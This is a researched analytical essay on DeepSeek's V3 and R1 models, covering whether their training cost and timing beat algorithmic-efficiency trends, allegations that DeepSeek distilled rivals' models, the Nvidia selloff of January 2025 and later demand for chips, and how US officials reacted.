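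Epoch AI compared V3 with the same Meta model and still concluded that the improvement was not highly unusual. But at Epoch's own rate of threefold a year, a tenfold saving should take about two years. Its conclusion holds only if Meta's model was already well behind the best methods when it came out.

R1 was probably cheaper or earlier than should have been expected. Six months before Meta released Llama 3.1, DeepSeek had published a mixture-of-experts design that saved 60% to 70% of the computation, but Meta did not use it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong later wrote that Meta was widely believed to have used a great deal of compute on Llama 3.1 405B to make up for inefficient methods.

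### Amodei's case that V3 was on trend

Amodei knew what Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost to train, so he could make a comparison that outsiders could not, though he gave the amount only as "a few $10M's". He said that V3 performed close to American models seven to ten months older. By his estimate, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should by then have been three to four times cheaper to train. He thought V3 was worse than those models by about as much as if their training compute had been halved, and considered even that generous to DeepSeek. He therefore estimated that V3 should have been about eight times cheaper than they were. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only 5.4 times cheaper, which is why Amodei called DeepSeek "on-trend at best".

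His rounding slightly favored his conclusion. At a factor of 4 a year, seven to ten months give a saving of 2.2 to 3.2 times, or 4.5 to 6.3 times after doubling. V3's actual saving was 3.6 to 7.2 times if the Claude model cost between $20 million and $40 million, which puts V3 on the trend rather than below it.

The argument depends heavily on Amodei's doubling, because without it V3 beat the trend at every price in that range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later gave the doubling some support. It combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and estimated how much extra compute it takes to move up that scale. GPT-4o scored 1.77, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81, and the October 2024 version scored 1.97. By the paper's conversion, a model level with GPT-4o would need about 1.3 times as much compute to match the June version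 and 3.3 times as much to match the October one. If V3 was roughly as good as GPT-4o, a factor of 2 is reasonable.

Amodei was not a neutral judge, because he ran a competitor of DeepSeek, had called for stricter export controls a few weeks earlier, and wrote that his main goal in the essay was to defend them. Readers also could not check his figure for the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Patel and colleagues gave a similar figure, but they had read his essay and may have taken it from there.

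Still, he called V3 "the real innovation", said Anthropic had taken notice of it in December, and accepted DeepSeek's $6 million figure at face value apart from a doubt about the token count. He also corrected his earlier statement that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s.

Meta was the only large American developer that published both its models and its GPU-hours, so careful outsiders such as Karpathy would have compared V3 with Llama and been surprised. People at Anthropic, such as Amodei, could compare it with Claude and would have been much less surprised. The other American companies' secrecy therefore made DeepSeek look more exceptional than it was.

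Amodei and Patel's team agreed that it was new for a Chinese company, DeepSeek, to be the first to show this combination of cost and capability in public. Observers can use a trend in costs to predict roughly when someone will reach a given price, but not who it will be.

### What later estimates change

Ho and colleagues published a higher rate in December 2025. They modelled capability as:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

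Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave a k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a yearly factor of about 6.

At that rate V3 should have been 3.1 times cheaper than GPT-4o and 2.1 times cheaper than Llama 3.1 405B, so the new estimate closes little of the gap. It is also very uncertain, because Ho and colleagues estimated k from only three families of Meta models, and their results ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year.

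Other estimates are higher. In 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50. Its writer had doubts about such large numbers because GPT-2 and V3 are almost six years apart, so a factor of 10 a year implies about a millionfold gain in efficiency between two models that look fairly similar. He suspected that much of the progress came from better data, and that some methods save more compute when used on larger models.

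He also admitted that one of his earlier papers assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is "clearly false". This matters for DeepSeek because an industry average cannot show whether one laboratory is unusually efficient.

The highest estimate is the most relevant to a company following others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Followers can progress faster than the frontier because they know the goal is possible and can learn from the leader's published methods or train on its model's outputs. The analysis found factors of 16 to 60 a year, depending on the averaging method. These rates imply that V3 should have been 3 to 6 times cheaper than Llama and 6 to 13 times cheaper than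 GPT-4o, which makes the apparent 12-fold saving over GPT-4o look almost normal.

But nobody had published that estimate by January 2025, and it draws on models released after other companies could read DeepSeek's papers. It helps explain V3, but it is not a fair standard for judging what people expected at the time. Based on the rates available then, V3 was several times cheaper than anyone had reason to expect from public information.

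### Whether R1 came early

Before releasing its first reasoning model, OpenAI told senior officials, including some from the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of rivals. Katrina Mulligan, who works on the company's relations with military and intelligence officials, gave this account at a Washington conference in June 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025).

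OpenAI's forecast implied that a competitor would arrive between mid-January and mid-March 2025, counting from the announcement of o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, near the start of that range. The Washington Times counts five months from the briefings to R1, which puts it in the middle. DeepSeek's November preview came sooner than OpenAI had forecast, but it was a weaker model.

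Mulligan said OpenAI was surprised that the first laboratory to catch up "was not a U.S. lab; it was a Chinese lab". She gave this account after the event, and her company looks better if it predicted the timing correctly. But the account is specific, and the people she named as having heard the forecast could contradict her.

Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, recalled that when o1 appeared, many outside observers assumed OpenAI's method was years ahead of any foreign competitor's. R1 came much earlier than these observers expected, but about when OpenAI expected. Their expectations differed because they knew different things about how hard the method was to copy.

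### Why reasoning was quick to copy

Ball thought OpenAI had probably made its breakthrough with a simple method, much the same reinforcement learning on checkable problems that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. OpenAI had not published the details, but o1 showed that a method of this kind worked. Epoch AI compares the effect to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed after one had shown it was possible. It also cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

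Reasoning was also cheap to improve at first. Amodei explained that companies had spent years scaling up ordinary training, so further gains there were expensive, while reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. For a short time, several companies could therefore build good reasoning models if they started from a strong base model. He guessed that R1 had been very cheap to make once V3 existed, and DeepSeek later reported a cost of $294,000, which supported his guess.

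Epoch AI judged in January 2025 that most of the difficulty in making R1 was getting a base model as good, cheap and fast as V3. Anyone estimating when DeepSeek would match o1 should therefore have moved their estimate earlier when V3 came out in December 2024.

Google had also released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, about a month before R1. Patel and colleagues considered it as good as R1 and noted that it was cheaper. If they were right, an American company caught up with OpenAI before DeepSeek did, and sooner than OpenAI had forecast. But Ball called R1 the first model to match o1 publicly. Google had published results on only three benchmarks, which were too few to settle the disagreement.

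Patel and colleagues wrote that Google's model "received none of the hype". They blamed Google's marketing and a poor user experience, and thought that R1 had benefited from being a surprise from China. Amodei suspected that R1 fascinated people because it showed users its reasoning, which he believed no earlier model had done. DeepSeek's own preview had done so two months before R1 without becoming famous, so visible reasoning may have helped R1 but was not enough by itself to make a model famous.

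### Whether DeepSeek copied its rivals' models

A less flattering explanation for both the low cost and the speed is distillation, which here means training a model on the outputs of another company's model, usually a stronger one. In late January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, but it did not publish the evidence.

Ball reported that V3's answers often described it as a model made by OpenAI, and thought there was a strong chance that DeepSeek had trained it on OpenAI's outputs. Patel and colleagues also believed that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI. But by 2024 the web was full of text written by ChatGPT, so a model could learn to produce such answers even if its developer hadn't deliberately collected anything from OpenAI.

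DeepSeek gave much the same explanation when reviewers for *Nature* asked. Gibney reported in September 2025 that the company denied R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model, V3, had been exposed to AI-generated text on the web. The denial covers only the reasoning examples and does not address how much V3 gained from OpenAI's text.

The denial is believable as far as reasoning is concerned. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it through OpenAI's product. Other groups also soon got R1-Zero's method to work on smaller models. Their success shows that DeepSeek did not need to copy, though it does not prove that DeepSeek copied nothing.

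OpenAI had good reason to hide the working. DeepSeek demonstrated this itself by fine-tuning smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's outputs.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's outputs | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's outputs | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's outputs | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |

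According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens were enough for this, very few compared with the 14.8 trillion in V3's main training. Epoch AI tentatively thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities severalfold.

A saving of that size could help explain how V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B with an eleventh of the chip time. If the mixture-of-experts design saved as much in V3 as in DeepSeek's early tests, a further three- to fourfold saving is still unexplained. Better engineering and better data could account for it, and so could data from a rival's model. Outsiders could not separate these causes without seeing the training data.

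Anthropic made more detailed accusations in 2026. It first accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling from Claude. Later, according to the South China Morning Post, three American government agencies, including the FBI and the NSA, accused six Chinese companies of an industrial campaign to steal American models' outputs. Anthropic then published a report claiming that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly sent their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own.

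Anthropic competes with these companies, but it can see who uses its service, so its claims are stronger evidence than the V3 outputs that misidentified the model's developer. The claims are still poor evidence about R1, because they concern Claude, while the January 2025 allegation concerned OpenAI's models, and because a company's conduct in 2026 does not show what it did in 2024.

If the claim about customers' requests is true, a person testing DeepSeek's online service may sometimes have been testing Claude. Researchers can avoid this by downloading the open weights and running the model themselves.

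A sensible forecast of when another lab would match o1 also had to allow for distillation, because followers have a strong incentive to learn from a leader's outputs. Proof that DeepSeek had used distillation would make its engineering less impressive, but it would not make R1's arrival harder to foresee.

### The gap in 2026

Amodei and Patel's team both expected followers to find it harder to keep up as spending on reasoning grew. That had not clearly happened by April 2026. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had stayed roughly the same distance behind American ones on its index of benchmark results. It did, however, expect American companies' new data centres to widen the gap in computing power.

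Other estimates from 2026 vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | Estimate of China's lag |
|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index, March | 2.7% in performance |
| DeepSeek's report on V4, April | 3 to 6 months, for V4-Pro in reasoning |
| Liang Wenfeng, May | 6 to 18 months, for China's industry |
| China Daily, October | About 3% in performance |

The percentages come from The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). China Daily, which is state-owned, called 3% the lowest gap on record, although Stanford's figure from seven months earlier was lower. A difference in scores is also a poor measure of time, because two models a year apart in development can score 3% apart on a test that is easy for both.

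Liang's estimate became public in July. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reported that he blamed the lag mainly on a shortage of computing power, not a lack of talent. He had made the remarks at an investor meeting two months earlier, and a transcript leaked on 23 July, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). Liang had some interest in telling investors that money and chips were the main obstacle, since that gave them a reason to provide more money, but he had less reason to exaggerate how far behind his own company was.

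Yet Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reported that, according to the minutes of the meeting, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies. The company hoped to cut the gap to three to six months, but its V4 report had already given that as the gap in April. Both estimates can be true if the report compared V4-Pro with released models on reasoning tests, while Liang was thinking of all the American companies' capabilities, including those of unreleased models.

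Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has made this point about Chinese models in general. In eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* he warned that the gap might be growing, because American companies had many models that they had not released. The relationship is simple:

internal gap = release gap + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

R1 came out about four months after o1-preview. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had kept a comparable model to itself for nine months and DeepSeek had done so for one month. OpenAI would then have had its model 4 + 9 − 1 = 12 months before DeepSeek, three times the gap between the releases. If DeepSeek had held its model back longer than OpenAI did, OpenAI's lead would have been under four months.

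In R1's case, outsiders had evidence of the direction of the error. When DeepSeek caught up with o1, OpenAI had already announced results for its successor, o3, which the public could not use. Patel and colleagues judged o3 significantly more capable than either o1 or R1.

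## Why markets reacted a week late and what they inferred

DeepSeek published its cost figure in the last days of December 2024 and released R1 on 20 January 2025. Nvidia's shares did not fall sharply until 27 January. Investors concluded that the world would need fewer AI chips than they had thought, but chip sales have since risen.

### From the V3 report to the fall

DeepSeek launched V3 on 26 December, and its technical report put the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million. R1 followed on Monday 20 January, a US public holiday and the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, so Americans could not trade on the news until Tuesday, which left four trading days before the weekend.

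Interest grew during those days. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary working paper from Singapore Management University, charts American Google searches for "DeepSeek", which jumped on the release date, climbed steadily and peaked on 28 January. Alexandr Wang gave his CNBC interview about DeepSeek's chips that week, and the law professor Angela Zhang argued in the Financial Times that American export controls had made Chinese developers more efficient.

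On Friday 24 January R1 tied for first place on Chatbot Arena, and on Saturday the Hong Kong group reported its small-scale version of the training method. Miles Brundage, a policy expert who had recently left OpenAI, discussed DeepSeek on a podcast over the weekend. On Sunday the AI sceptic Gary Marcus made an argument like Zhang's on his blog, and DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US App Store.

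The selling began in Asia on Monday morning. Advantest, a Japanese maker of chip-testing equipment, lost 8.8% (Gülen, *China's 20x cheaper AI just triggered a tech stock meltdown*, 2025). By the European close, the equipment maker ASML was down 7% and ASM International 12% (Morningstar, *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption*). In New York, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value (Kahn, *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, 2025).

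*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at the Bank of Italy, gives the price changes from Friday's close to Monday's. Nvidia fell 17.0% and the SOX index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%. The S&P 500, which covers large American companies across industries, fell only 1.5%. Amazon gained 0.2% and Meta 1.9%.

Shares in power companies also fell, because they had risen on the expectation that data centres would need much more electricity. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reports that by mid-afternoon Constellation Energy was down 20% and Vistra more than 25%.

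Taboga warns against treating any of his figures as the effect of R1. They are price changes from a period when many companies were reporting earnings, and he did not adjust them for other news. That news could have made the fall larger or smaller, so 17.0% is not even an upper limit on R1's effect on Nvidia. Still, the companies that fell hardest all stood to profit from building AI data centres, so DeepSeek is the obvious explanation for most of the fall, even if nobody can say exactly how much.

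Chip shares rallied on Tuesday, according to Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium*, and people on Wall Street were calling the selloff overdone (Confino, *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, 2025).

### Did investors learn something new?

Markets may have reacted late because some important information arrived only at the end of the week. The Chatbot Arena result showed that people liked R1's answers about as much as o1's. The Hong Kong result suggested that the method worked outside DeepSeek, and the app's ranking showed that the public wanted the product.

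But Nvidia's shares fell over the cost of training, and none of this was about that cost. The figure had been public for a month. The day after the fall, UBS's investor note *Tech stocks slide on DeepSeek concerns* pointed out that V3 was already computationally efficient when it came out in December. If anything, the app's success was a reason to expect DeepSeek to need more chips, since every new user adds to the computation needed to run the model.

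A second possibility is that investors knew DeepSeek's claims and were waiting for someone to confirm them. This fits R1's abilities, which outsiders confirmed during the week, but it fits the cost badly. Nobody published an independent confirmation of the $5.576 million figure between 20 and 27 January, and anyone satisfied with checking the arithmetic could have done so in December. Doubts about DeepSeek's chips were also growing because of what Wang had just told CNBC.

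### Did attention arrive late?

The remaining explanation is that most investors had not noticed DeepSeek, or had not thought about it, until the last weekend of January. The search data support this, but searches peaked the day after markets fell. Many people were probably looking up a company they had just seen in the financial news.

*Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) shows in more detail who noticed DeepSeek and when. It covers 17 groups of Bluesky users, 6 interested in AI and 11 from academic disciplines, with 277 to 3,535 people in each. The researchers recorded who followed whom and searched everyone's posts from 1 January to 1 March 2025 for "deepseek" or "deep seek".

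They then fitted a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. A user who has not yet posted about DeepSeek can start for two reasons, because of news from outside the network or because people the user follows are posting about it:

rate of starting to post = outside influence + spreading rate × number of followed accounts now posting

Huynh and colleagues measured outside influence by looking only at users who followed nobody posting about DeepSeek at the time. They compared how often these users started posting about it on 27 January with how often they did so in a quiet period. They summarised the spread inside each group with a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for a disease. A conversation can grow through the network on its own if this number is above 1, but dies out without further news if it is below 1.

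| Group | Share who posted about DeepSeek | Outside influence on 27 January, compared with a quiet period | Peak reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI interest | 21.1% | 52 times | 1.43 |
| AI research | 10.7% | 19 times | 1.37 |
| Computer science | 9.7% | 78 times | 1.46 |
| Economics | 5.1% | 342 times | 1.03 |
| Genetics and biotechnology | 2.0% | 76 times | 0.74 |

After R1's release on 20 January, posting rose a little among engineers and the three groups at the top of the table. It stayed largely flat in the other groups until 27 January. Economists are the group in the study most like people who follow markets. They responded very strongly to outside news, but their reproduction number was close to 1, so their conversation could only just grow from person to person. AI researchers had the smallest jump, probably because they already mentioned DeepSeek in ordinary weeks.

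This pattern is consistent with knowledge of DeepSeek staying among specialists for a week, but it does not show that attention caused the fall in share prices. Huynh and colleagues chose 27 January as the event date because of the app rankings, the press coverage and the market fall itself. In most groups the number of active users peaked at about midday on 28 January. The study counts a user as active for 24 hours after a post, so most of these people had posted in the previous 24 hours, when Nvidia was already falling or had fallen. Many were presumably posting about the crash. Bluesky users are also not a sample of investors, and the study's method of finding them favoured prominent accounts.

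Finance studies do not fully explain the delay either. Zhao added up abnormal returns from 21 to 28 January, meaning the part of a share's movement that general market movements do not predict. AI providers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6% on average. Among 3,474 other American companies, those that had mentioned generative AI in their earnings calls did 1.2% better than those that had not. Investors apparently distinguished companies that sell computing from companies that could use cheap AI, which they would not have done in a blind panic. But the period covers both the release and the crash, and Zhao acknowledges that share prices alone cannot rule out hype driven by attention.

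*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) found that, around model releases by frontier providers, the shares that tend to rise most when AI use grows faster outperformed those that tend to rise least by an average of 1.7% over five days. An average across releases cannot explain why markets took a week to react to R1. *Volatility Clustering in Semiconductor Stock Returns* (Adelabu and Popoola, 2026) dated the DeepSeek event to R1's release on 20 January and found that bad news about AI, such as a new competitor, raised the volatility of Nvidia, AMD and Intel shares more than good news did.

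Late attention is the best of the three explanations, but it must also account for some people who had studied V3 in December and still had no reason to sell Nvidia, because they did not think cheaper training would reduce the demand for chips. SemiAnalysis had been writing about DeepSeek for months. Epoch AI argued that better algorithms tend to increase spending on compute. If such views were common among specialists before the crash, the cost figure did not move prices until it reached people who drew a different conclusion from it. The app's rise on a Sunday gave those people a reason to look, and Monday was their first chance to trade.

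### From cheap training to lower chip profits

Before R1, according to Javier Correonero, an analyst at Morningstar, the case for investing in AI's suppliers was that "more spending led to better outcomes for AI models". DeepSeek seemed to have achieved the outcome without the spending. Spelled out, the argument for selling Nvidia had four steps:

1. DeepSeek trained a model close to the best American ones for about $6 million.
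2. Other developers can therefore train equally good models for similar amounts.
3. They will therefore buy fewer chips than analysts had forecast.
4. Nvidia's profits will therefore be lower.

The first step was roughly true of a single training run, though newspapers often overstated it. McKenna, for example, compared DeepSeek's "under $6 million" with what OpenAI had reportedly spent to develop o1, and put DeepSeek's cost at 3% to 5% of OpenAI's. The second step was also reasonable, because DeepSeek had published its methods. The fourth follows easily from the third.

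The third step is the weak one because it assumes that developers want a model of a certain quality and will stop buying chips once they have it. In practice they compete to have the best model, and, as Heim and Huang argued about the export controls, a developer with more efficient methods can keep its chips and train something better. Brundage made the same point on the podcast one or two days before the crash, when he listed further uses for spare computing power, such as running more experiments and sampling more answers from a model.

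The step also treats training runs as the main use of chips. Heim and Huang put the share of a typical AI company's computing that goes to serving users at 60% to 80%, which leaves 20% to 40% for research. Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute. Combining the two gives a rough idea of what was at stake:

20% to 40% × 9.6% ≈ 2% to 4%

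A company with these proportions could have cut the computing needed for its final training runs to zero and still needed at least 96% of its chips. The numbers come from different sources and years, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the $5.576 million figure had little to do with total demand for chips.

Investors could have made a better argument based on the cost of running models, which DeepSeek's methods also reduced. Most chips are used to run models, so if each answer needs far less computing and people ask for the same number of answers, Nvidia sells fewer chips.

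UBS thought the fall reflected worries that did not depend on efficiency, about price wars and whether the large American technology companies could keep up their capital spending. If anyone can download a model as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI may be unable to charge enough to pay for its data centres. Nvidia would then lose sales because its customers could not afford the chips, even if they still wanted them. Meta's rise is weak evidence that investors were not mainly worried about this. Meta buys enormous numbers of chips and gives its own models away, so it had more to gain from cheaper AI than to lose from lower prices.

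### Whether cheaper AI uses more chips

On the day of the crash, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to the selloff by citing the Jevons paradox. The British economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, wrote that "the markets are getting it wrong" and made the same argument about computing.

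Kahn gave the condition under which this works, which is that demand must respond strongly to price. Suppose the computing needed for one answer falls by a factor f, and the number of answers people want rises by f to the power e, where e measures how strongly demand responds. Then:

change in total computing = f^e ÷ f = f^(e − 1)

If each answer takes a tenth as much computing, the effect on total computing depends on e, the price elasticity of demand for answers. If e is 1.2, people want about 16 times as many answers and total computing rises by 58%. If e is 0.8, they want about 6 times as many and total computing falls by 37%. Total computing rises only if e is above 1, and in January 2025 nobody had a good estimate of e.

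Reasoning models gave some grounds for expecting a high value. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for computing has no natural saturation point as long as more of it produces better answers, since a model can always write a longer chain of working or check itself again. A driver, by contrast, needs no more petrol once the journey is over. The argument is slightly overstated, because whoever pays for the computing will stop when the improvement is no longer worth the price.

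Others object to treating Jevons's observation as a rule. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on using AI to evaluate work, says the analogy "should not be converted into a law". The outcome depends on how demand responds, what people can substitute, and the other costs of using the technology. A company that gets its AI for free may still have to pay staff to check the output.

Substitution matters particularly for Nvidia because its market position is stronger in chips for training models than in chips for running them, where AMD, Google and Amazon have alternatives. Total computing could therefore grow while Nvidia's share of it shrank. Kahn thought Nvidia's revenue could still rise in that case because the market would be larger.

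Nadella and Gelsinger also had their own interests. Microsoft had committed to huge spending on data centres and needed shareholders to believe the capacity would be used.

### What happened to demand

Nvidia took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up 86% from $44 billion a year earlier, according to Taboga. Most of Nvidia's sales are to data centres, so the figure is a rough guide to how much data-centre owners were spending on equipment, though it leaves out buildings, power and other companies' chips.

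He also estimated how many tokens people used each week through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of different models.

| Week beginning | All models, trillions of tokens | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

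Total use on OpenRouter grew about 109-fold in 18 months, while use of the four American companies' closed models grew 39-fold. Those models' share hardly changed in the first year after R1, and the large move to other models came in 2026. R1 itself therefore does not seem to have taken many customers from the American companies on OpenRouter.

The table is weaker evidence about AI as a whole. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens, and they think its users are unusually sophisticated. Some of the growth must come from customers switching to OpenRouter from other services.

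Taboga calls the rise in chip sales "Jevons paradox in practice". The rise does show that investors who sold in January 2025 were wrong about the direction of demand. But to tell whether cheaper AI was the reason, one would have to know how many chips companies would have bought if AI prices had stayed high. AI also became able to do more. Borri and colleagues found that the share of OpenRouter's tokens used by agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps using other software, rose from almost none in 2024 to about half by April 2026. People might have paid for many of those tokens even at the old prices, though an agent that uses thousands of tokens per step would be hard to sell at $60 per million.

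There is better evidence that cheap open models found new users. In 2025 Zhao surveyed more than 900 listed Chinese companies, and 23.2% said they already used DeepSeek. According to Taboga, the US startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. On the day of the crash, Dan Ives, a Wedbush analyst known for his optimism about technology shares, predicted that no major American company would build on DeepSeek. Lindy is not a major company, but Ives's prediction now looks weaker than the conclusion it supported, that Nvidia would be fine.

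Demand for chips rose, and investors who acted on the training cost in January did worse than those who had overlooked it in December. That alone does not make the selling irrational, because a share price reflects many possible futures, and one good year and a half cannot prove that there was no risk of a collapse in demand. If investors thought a collapse would halve Nvidia's value, the 17% fall means that they had raised its probability by about 34 percentage points. An increase that large was still hard to justify from a training cost that had been public for a month and concerned a small part of the demand for chips.

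### V4 and Kimi K3

The market's response to a later DeepSeek release gives some idea of whether investors had learned from R1. Nvidia's shares rose when DeepSeek released its preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. V4 was very cheap to use, and press reports linked it to Huawei's chips, so investors who still reasoned as they had in January 2025 would have had two reasons to sell.

Investors may have learned that cheap models do not reduce chip sales, since they had watched Nvidia's revenue climb for more than a year. But V4 was also less alarming than R1. DeepSeek published no training cost for it, so there was no equivalent of the $6 million headline. DeepSeek also said that V4-Pro still trailed the best American models, and investors had long expected a successor to V3. One share's movement on one day is also weak evidence, particularly when it is not adjusted for the rest of the market.

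The second release was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 16 July 2026. It ranked third on a widely used index of model capabilities, and this time markets reacted at once. The table compares the price changes that Taboga collected.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
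| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (listed as Zhipu) | not listed | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but the losses were spread differently across companies. Nvidia fell nearly twice as far as the semiconductor index in January 2025 but less than the index in July 2026. The worst losses in July were at two Chinese laboratories that compete directly with Moonshot.

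Taboga explains the difference by what investors learned from each release. R1 suggested that good AI might need much less computing, which was bad news for chip companies. Kimi K3 didn't suggest this. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half of OpenAI's price for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kimi K3 used a lot of tokens, so running the full set of tests behind the index cost only 29% less than with OpenAI's model. Investors learned that another company was selling very good models at roughly the existing price, and that hurt companies that sold little else. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models, but they have large businesses in other areas, and their shares barely moved.

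This account is plausible, but the comparison is seriously limited because MiniMax and Z.ai were not yet listed in January 2025, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have hurt them just as badly. Before Kimi K3, Z.ai had the highest-scoring open-weight model on the same index, and investors may have priced its shares on the assumption that it would keep that position. The July figures also cover two days of trading, while the January figures cover only one.

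The effect of a model was also hard to isolate in July because semiconductor shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. TechTimes, in a headline Taboga cites, nevertheless credited Kimi K3 with wiping $3.3 trillion from chip stocks. If the general decline in semiconductors accounted for most of Nvidia's 4.6% fall, Kimi K3 may have had almost no effect on Nvidia's share price.

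The quick reaction is consistent with either explanation for the 2025 delay, investors' inattention or slow confirmation. After R1, investors had good reason to follow Chinese laboratories, so the news did not need a week to reach them. Confirmation also came faster. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the index, published its ranking of Kimi K3 the day after the release, while R1's ranking on Chatbot Arena took four days.

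Within days of the release, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it did not have enough computing capacity to serve them.

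## What governments knew and why officials were surprised

Intelligence agencies classify most of what they write, so nobody outside government knows whether American agencies warned of DeepSeek's progress before January 2025. Officials who said they were surprised may have received no warning, or they may have missed or disbelieved one.

The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article written soon after R1, acknowledges that outsiders can hardly tell what U.S. intelligence agencies knew. It still infers that the agencies had probably not gone beyond initial research, because senior Biden and Trump officials professed surprise. Public surprise is weak evidence for that conclusion, partly because the Trump administration had a political reason to sound surprised. It could blame DeepSeek's success on the Biden administration.

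### What officials said

The week the market fell, President Trump called the DeepSeek news a "wake-up call" for American companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). The Cipher Brief reported that his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, repeated the phrase and said the National Security Council was reviewing DeepSeek's national security implications. The review suggests that the White House had no finished assessment, although an administration in its second week might have wanted its own even if one existed.

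Senators expressed as much doubt as surprise. Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked reporters, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" Anyone could already test that by downloading R1. John Cornyn said someone had suggested to him that morning that China might be lying. Senators who doubted a publicly available model would probably also have doubted a forecast of it. Ted Cruz blamed the Biden administration's AI policies, while Mike Rounds thought the country was "on the right track".

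When the heads of the intelligence agencies testified before Warner's committee in March, much of the questioning was about a leaked group chat on strikes in Yemen, according to the transcript in CNN's *Top U.S. Intel Officials Testify on War Plans Leak* (2025). Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said China was having a "boom" in generative AI. Senator Todd Young asked John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, where technological friction with China would arise next, after Huawei and TikTok. Ratcliffe mentioned quantum computing and quantum sensing, and offered a fuller answer in the classified session. These statements do not show what the agencies had known in January.

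Estonia's foreign intelligence service worried more about influence than capability, warning that DeepSeek's spread "provides a channel for promoting Chinese propaganda in the West", according to Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026). CSIS reports that Chinese President Xi Jinping included Liang in a meeting with technology executives on 17 February 2025, four weeks after R1's release.

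### Where a warning can fail

In her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter called evidence pointing to a coming event a "signal" and the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it "noise". She argued that Washington had plenty of signals before the attack, but that they were easy to pick out only afterwards.

A warning can fail because agencies don't collect the evidence, analysts don't recognise what it means, or decision-makers don't take in what analysts tell them.

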